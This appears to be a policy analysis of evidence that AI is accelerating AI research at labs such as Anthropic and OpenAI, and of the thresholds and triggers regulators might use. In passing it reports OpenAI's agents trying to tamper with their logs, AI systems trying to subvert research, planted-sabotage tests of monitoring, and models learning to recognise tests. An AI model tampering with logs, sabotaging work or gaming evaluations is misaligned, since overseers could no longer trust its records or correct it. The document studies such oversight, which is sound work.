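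People are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's early 2025 trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and Anthropic's staff use them all day, so their error is probably smaller now. But they may still mistake doing more work for achieving more. METR (2026) surveyed AI users in May and asked about speed and value separately, because people take on extra tasks that were not worth doing before AI made them quick. Anthropic's 2025 study of 132 of its staff found that they would otherwise have skipped 27% of the work they did with Claude, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. Some of that work is useful, but counting all of it as a speedup would exaggerate AI's effect on research.

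Code is easier to count. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and added that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, worked out what the figure implies for research. He starts with a standard formula from economics:

output = C^0.5 × N^0.5

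Here C is the code a researcher produces and N is everything else they do, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The powers of one-half reflect his assumption that researchers used to spend about half their time coding. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that code and other work can partly replace each other. Kwa shows that relaxing this assumption changes the result little. If code were almost useless without more thinking, researchers would spend less of their time coding, and they could produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding at least 23 times as productive. The time freed for thinking would still raise their output about 2.8 times. If code could replace thinking almost entirely, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding. Much of the eightfold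 rise in code would then come from the extra hours, and their output would again rise by close to 2.8 times.

The eightfold figure is weak because the new code may be less useful than the old. AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose, and it makes marginal projects easy enough to attempt. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush objected that if AI code were 1.5 times as long and about half of it had little value, the real increase would be closer to 2.5 times than eight.

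A company's pace of progress also depends on its computing power, so the pace rises by less than its staff's productivity does. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which the pace is proportional to labour productivity to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. The table applies this to the eightfold figure, with computing power held constant.

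| Assumption about the new code | Rise in useful code | Rise in a researcher's output | Rise in the company's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.83 times as long (METR's central estimate from the 2025 trial) | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times as long, and half of it barely useful | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

So the same count of code is consistent with anything from a modest gain to nearly a doubling. Kwa expected that a researcher's output had risen about 2.5 times. In the spring, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project had estimated about 1.6 times, which Todd thought would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. The AI Futures Project's default model then put takeoff about two years away.

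The formula can also be used to estimate productivity from the pace of progress. If AI use has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, as METR's figures imply, its researchers should be about 2.6 times as productive, which is close to Kwa's estimate and far below 12. A twelvefold productivity gain would make progress almost four times as fast, above the top of METR's range.

### How much research AI leads

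Productivity estimates describe people working with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to measure how much research AI does with little help.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of research in August 2026, the figure Aguirre cited, up from under 1% in February. The company's own models made these ratings, so a systematic error by those models would affect the level. It would affect the trend less if the same method produced every rating.

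The trend is steep, but the date of full automation remains uncertain. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 90% around the end of 2027. Many new technologies instead spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds that a given piece of work has switched to the new technology grow by a constant factor each month. On that curve, starting from 1% in February 2026, Claude's share would reach 90% by about February 2027. Todd, in a later extrapolation that thezvi quotes, expected Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to be near full automation by the end of that year. The last 10% could take much longer than either curve suggests if it consists of choosing research directions and judging ambiguous results.

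Anthropic's staff gave METR a more modest account, saying that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This can be true alongside the 26% because Claude may lead many small, checkable projects while people make the few decisions that determine how good the next model will be. In the 2025 study, Anthropic's engineers said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). The two percentages have different definitions, so the gap between them is a poor measure of progress in the year between.

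OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had still needed a person to step in. A system that needs this much help could save a researcher a good deal of time, but it could not run a self-improvement feedback loop. No outside organisation has measured OpenAI's acceleration as METR measured Anthropic's. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

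### A single gain or a continuing rise

A doubled pace could mean that Anthropic had one large gain from coding agents and then settled at a higher speed, or that each new model is speeding up the next. A factor measured over a year can't distinguish the two, because it is an average. The average would be 1.9 if the pace jumped to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025 and stayed there. It would also be 1.9 if the pace started at the old level and rose by the same percentage every month, reaching about 3.2 times the old pace by October 2026. The last row of the table applies both patterns to the earlier illustration, in which a danger was 36 months of ordinary progress away, and assumes that each pattern continues.

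| | One jump | Continuing rise |
|---|---|---|
| Average pace over the year | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pace in October 2026 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Time to cover 36 months of ordinary progress | 19 months | under 8 months |

A legislature that needs 12 months to act would be in time in the first case and too late in the second. METR's best estimate for October 2026, about twice the old pace, is closer to the first column, but METR would not be surprised by three times the old pace. METR also saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and warns that it may have given this too little weight.

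METR's findings on bottlenecks bear more directly on whether the rise can continue. It saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, and no strong diminishing returns. One would expect both findings if r were high enough to sustain a loop. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the 11 weeks and says it is not confident in its final view. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how strong this evidence is.

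Some of the most quoted figures would look the same whether AI had sped up research once or was about to do so repeatedly. Employees would write much more code and feel much faster in either case. Market data that Todd collected in the spring is ambiguous in the same way. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing about eightfold a year in early 2026. The rental price of AI chips rose 30% in four months after years of decline. Better algorithms would make each chip more valuable, but so would a rush of customers buying coding agents.

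The steady trend in Epoch's index and the lower factor of 1.4 across companies support a gradual account, but they also fit a fast loop that has begun inside one company but not yet reached released models. Progress across the three unreleased models would be a better test, since METR has scored each of them. If the second had improved on the first more quickly than the first improved on its predecessor, and the third more quickly still, without a matching rise in computing power for agents and experiments, a single jump would be an unlikely explanation.

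## What evidence should move a policymaker from one regime to the other

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed surprised many forecasters. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The newsletter's author hardly changed his view because he had already expected something like a doubling. A policymaker reading the same estimate has to decide how much it should change her mind, and whether that is enough to change the rule she supports.

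### How far one finding should move her

Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 30% chance that a self-improvement loop is fast, meaning that it would outrun a graduated limit. An investigation then finds that a company's progress has doubled in speed. She thinks this finding had a 60% chance of turning up if the loop is fast and a 30% chance if it is gradual. In 100 such cases, 30 loops would be fast and 18 of them would produce the finding, while 70 would be gradual and 21 of them would produce it. The loop is therefore fast in 18 of the 39 cases with the finding, so her probability rises from 30% to about 46%.

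She should now support a ban if her probability that the loop is fast exceeds C/(C + H), where C is the loss from an unnecessary ban and H is the harm a ban averts if the loop is fast. If H is four times C, this threshold is 20%, and she should have supported a ban even before the finding. If H equals C, the threshold is 50%, and she should still oppose one. The finding changes her decision only if H is between about 1.2 and 2.3 times C. People who disagree strongly about H can therefore update correctly on the same report without changing their positions.

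The finding is weaker evidence if something else could explain it, such as Anthropic catching up with its competitors. If something unrelated to the loop would produce the finding half the time, whichever kind of loop exists, the finding would appear in 80% of fast cases and 65% of gradual ones. The policymaker's probability of a fast loop would then rise only to about 35%.

Redaction also weakens it, but by less. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the investigators misread the hidden evidence, and that if they did, they would have reported a doubling 45% of the time under either kind of loop. Her probability then rises to about 41%. She still shouldn't ignore the hidden evidence, since METR found it the most informative.

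The policymaker also has to avoid counting the same evidence several times. METR's assessment, Anthropic's risk report, its technical documents on new models and its share prospectus all draw on the company's internal data. If she treated them as four independent findings, each twice as likely under a fast loop, she would put the probability of a fast loop at 87%.

### What each indicator would show

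Evidence is more useful if it would be much more likely under one kind of loop than under the other. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the consequences of that automation. They range from controlled experiments to staff surveys and spending records. The researchers recommend reading the metrics together because none is reliable by itself.

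The most direct sign of a software loop would be faster software progress without faster growth in computing power. One of the 14 metrics is the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given test score. Outsiders can estimate this for some released models by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, but only the companies can do it for unreleased ones.

Faster efficiency gains can mislead a regulator if a company is also buying more chips to run its research agents. The regulator would need to track the company's efficiency gains, its compute for experiments and its compute for agents over time. If efficiency gains sped up while both kinds of compute stayed flat, the regulator would have strong evidence of a software feedback loop.

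Estimates of acceleration also depend on which models and tests are included. When METR included other companies' models, its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Tests also stop showing acceleration once new models reach the top of the scale, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

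**Research done without human direction.** Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research is the best-known number of this kind, but it relies on the company's own models to judge who led what. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest several records that would be harder to misjudge. A company could list the actions its agents may take without human approval, track its researchers' time with software, and survey how much AI takes part in decisions such as launching a training run.

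The list of permissions may be the most useful for a lawmaker, because a permission to launch training runs is close to what a bright line would forbid. But the list doesn't show whether a permission is used, and an engineer who approves everything would make it look safer than it is.

Spending records are easier to collect, but they are also easier to misread. As AI replaces staff, computing power should take a larger share of the research budget, but that share can also grow because prices rise. Suppose an AI lab spends $60 million on computing power and $40 million on staff. If the price of computing power rises by 30% and the lab buys the same amount, the share goes from 60% to 66% although the lab has automated nothing.

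A controlled trial would be better evidence. A company could give the same research tasks to people, to AI systems and to mixed teams. If the mixed teams did no better than AI alone, people would no longer be adding much to that work. Such trials are expensive, and their results depend on which tasks the company chooses, since well-defined tasks favor AI working alone.

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate about a software explosion needs experiments, and whether labour can replace compute is a good question to test. Tarn could choose half of its research teams at random and give them ten times as much AI labour, while every team kept the same computing power for experiments. After three months, it would compare how much each group had improved its training methods.

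The result would depend on σ, which measures how easily labour replaces chips. The table assumes that labour and chips start with equal weight.

| σ | Gain from ten times the AI labour | Most that unlimited labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | about 30 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | no limit |

The trial could probably distinguish the first row from the last, which would be a large advance on Whitfill and Wu's 27 observations. It would struggle to distinguish 0.83 from 1, which give nearly the same gains after a tenfold increase but very different gains after a thousandfold one. Teams might also share ideas, which would hide the difference between the two groups. Only an AI company could run the trial at a realistic scale, and it would be reluctant to publish the result because competitors could use it to decide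 how to spend their money.

Direct estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are currently too imprecise to change a policymaker's view much. If the uncertainty around the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision follows a bell curve, there is about an 84% chance that r is above 1. If growing computing power had inflated that estimate by 0.4, the chance would be 50%.

Estimates of r will get worse as automation spreads unless there are company figures on compute for AI workers, which Chan and colleagues want governments to collect. Suppose Tarn's human staff doubles once while its software doubles three times, which suggests an r of 3. If its total research effort, including AI workers, has doubled twice, r is only 1.5. Better data would not solve another problem, which is that economists have tested these models against growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would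 be many times faster.

**Time between model generations.** If each model helps to build the next one sooner, the gaps between models should shrink. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that this would leave less time to check each model before it starts work on its successor. Release dates are public but can mislead, because a company can split one improvement across three releases or keep its best model to itself for months. A regulator would do better to measure how long a company takes to gain a fixed number of points on a capability index, counting unreleased models. One short gap could be luck, but several in a row, each shorter than the last, would be hard to explain unless models were speeding up the work on their successors.

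A fast loop that people understand and control is less dangerous than a slower one that they don't, so evidence about oversight matters as well as evidence about speed. Companies could instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a test environment and record how often their monitoring catches it. They could also track how often AI-written code is defective and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would worry if defects rose while AI took on a larger role in high-stakes decisions. The sabotage test is limited because a system that sabotages experiments under orders may behave differently from one that does so on its own initiative.

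The researchers suggest that companies report some of the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a speedup at a single company. If one of five equal companies doubled its pace and the others did not change, the industry's average pace would rise by only 20%.

None of these metrics has a set threshold for action. Anthropic publishes figures on productivity, AI's role in development and its own ability to oversee agents, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), it has not proposed levels that would trigger limits.

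### Thresholds that companies already use

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules the company sets for itself, includes a threshold for the overall pace of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can meet it in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace.

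The second test, which METR's staff call "dramatic acceleration", also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The second comparison could change the answer, because METR's factor of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6 if the company's fastest earlier period was 20% quicker than its average.

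Researchers disagree about whether Anthropic has met the test. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR published its view that the company had plausibly crossed it by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' assessment and the text of the policy that the company already seemed to have crossed it.

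On 10 November, in a second amendment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its general pace and the models it expects to build, not on the ones it already has. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

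Anthropic and Cotra now agree that the company has met its test, but disagree about whether the evidence is current or forecast. A test that allows forecasts can give earlier warning, which matters because Anthropic admits that it has in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because METR's public assessment leaves out Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the prospectus does not identify the models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date.

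Meeting the threshold has mild consequences. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for threats from its own staff and systems. It also plans more security research, regular tests for misalignment in its models, and reports that outsiders review. None of this slows the research itself. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced later in November slows its research, but only slightly.

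Anthropic also has a financial interest in the loop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. This gives Anthropic a reason to announce a crossing late. It counts in the company's favour that it announced one shortly before it planned to sell shares. But Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Investors may have heard first because companies can be sued for misleading them.

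The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

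A halt is a much stronger consequence than any of Anthropic's, but the test of pace is also much harder to meet. In the earlier illustration, the danger was 36 months of ordinary progress away. Three months at five times the ordinary pace would use up 15 of those months, and the remaining 21 would take just over four months at that pace. The progress OpenAI made while speeding up would shorten the warning further. OpenAI would have more time if it recognised a superhuman research scientist before the pace rose. Its recent models do not seem close to that, since Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

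### Evidence that should loosen a limit

Weaker evidence of danger should also lead policymakers to loosen a graduated limit and be less willing to support a ban. Suppose a fast loop has a 20% chance of showing a visible sign in any quarter, and a gradual one has a 5% chance of showing a false sign. After four quarters without a sign, the policymaker's 30% probability of a fast loop falls to about 18%. If her threshold for supporting a ban is 20%, she should stop supporting it.

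Quarters without a speedup are weaker evidence of a slow takeoff while people still do much of the research, because self-improvement that will later be fast may look gradual until automation is nearly complete. They are also weaker evidence under a strict cap. If Tarn's agents are limited to 20% of its research computing, steady progress at Tarn may show only that the cap is working.

Other findings would be more informative, and most of the indicators can point either way.

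| Indicator | Reading that should tighten limits | Reading that should loosen them |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains at constant compute | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Doublings take longer although agents do more of the work |
| Research without human direction | AI begins to choose the research questions | The share stays level for a year |
| Trial of labour against compute | Ten times the labour triples output | Ten times the labour less than doubles output |
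| Estimates of r | The whole likely range is above 1 | The whole likely range is below 1 |
| Time per fixed gain in ability | It shrinks over several generations | It stays the same or grows |
| Tests of oversight | Monitoring misses more planted sabotage | Monitoring catches nearly all of it, even as models improve |

The first-row result that favors loosening restrictions would be particularly strong evidence. If progress slowed even as agents did more and more of the work, diminishing returns would be outweighing the gains from automation.

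Better oversight could justify a looser limit even if progress stayed fast. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI agents leave extensive logs of their work, and that a company can watch them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. Automating research might therefore make it easier to inspect. That benefit depends on the logs being accurate, and OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with theirs during the Hugging Face attack.

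### Late proof and false alarms

A regulator who turns these indicators into a trigger has to decide how much proof to require. Ordinary progress will sometimes set off the trigger if the bar is low, but a high bar may cause it to miss a fast loop or go off too late. The table compares two invented triggers for a ban, for a policymaker who gives a fast loop a 30% chance and thinks H is four times C.

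| | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it responds to a fast loop | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that it responds to a gradual loop | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that the loop is fast, given a response | 49% | 81% |
| Expected loss | 0.40 × C | 0.64 × C |

About half of the sensitive trigger's alarms are false, but it is the better choice on these figures because missing a fast loop is four times as bad as an unnecessary ban. The strict trigger would be better if H were less than about twice C. Both triggers have a lower expected loss than an immediate ban (0.7 × C) or never banning (1.2 × C).

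The comparison assumes that the trigger goes off in time, but stronger evidence usually takes longer to collect. In the earlier example of a company running at twice the ordinary pace, a year's delay in noticing left only six months of warning. A trigger that needed six months of data would leave 12 months, just enough for a legislature that needs a year to act. A more accurate trigger that needed a full year of data would leave that legislature six months short.

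Combining indicators can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each of three indicators detects a fast loop 70% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time. A rule that requires any two of them would detect a fast loop 78% of the time and give a false alarm 10% of the time. These rates hold only if the indicators' errors are independent, and three numbers from the same company's files may all be wrong for the same reason.

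A regulator can also require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. A light measure has a small C, so a modest probability is enough to justify it. One indicator might be enough to require monthly reports and a waiting period before a new model works on its successor. Two might trigger a tighter cap on automated research, and a halt might require several indicators together with a failed test of oversight. A false alarm at the first step would mean some paperwork and a few weeks' delay for a company. However, a very fast self-improvement loop could meet the conditions for several steps between reviews, so the regulator would need the power to skip steps.

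### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger tightens a limit as soon as a measurement crosses a threshold lawmakers set in advance, while a discretionary trigger leaves the decision to an official or a company. Automatic triggers are faster and leave no last-minute decision to lobby over. They also treat every company alike, which partly addresses Chan and colleagues' worry that a government might slow all companies except one it favours.

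Choosing the number is difficult. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a company near a limit of 2 could probably find a defensible method that kept it below. The law would have to fix the tests, the baseline period, the treatment of unreleased models and who does the calculation. But tests become too easy, and models may learn to recognise them, so someone would need the authority to replace them, which would bring back some discretion. Chan and colleagues concede that even defining an intelligence explosion precisely is tricky and needs more research.

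Discretion works better for evidence that nobody foresaw, but it has a poor record in the cases so far. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert and let the evaluation continue. American officials took Claude Fable offline because of a misunderstanding. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold it set and what happens if it has.

OpenAI's revised alarm procedure makes a pause the default unless staff can quickly show that a serious alert is false. As a compromise, a regulator could apply the same principle to a research cap. If two indicators crossed their thresholds, Tarn's cap would fall from 20% to 10% immediately and stay there until an outside panel found that the alarm was false. The panel would need a deadline, perhaps 60 days, so that officials could not keep the lower cap in place by failing to meet. If the panel missed its deadline, the cap could return to 20% while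 reporting duties continued.

Policymakers also need a default rule for missing data. Outsiders have measured the acceleration at Anthropic but not at OpenAI, so a trigger based on published figures would restrict Anthropic first, and every other company would learn to publish less. If failing to report lowered a company's cap just as a bad reading would, the company would gain nothing by withholding its figures.
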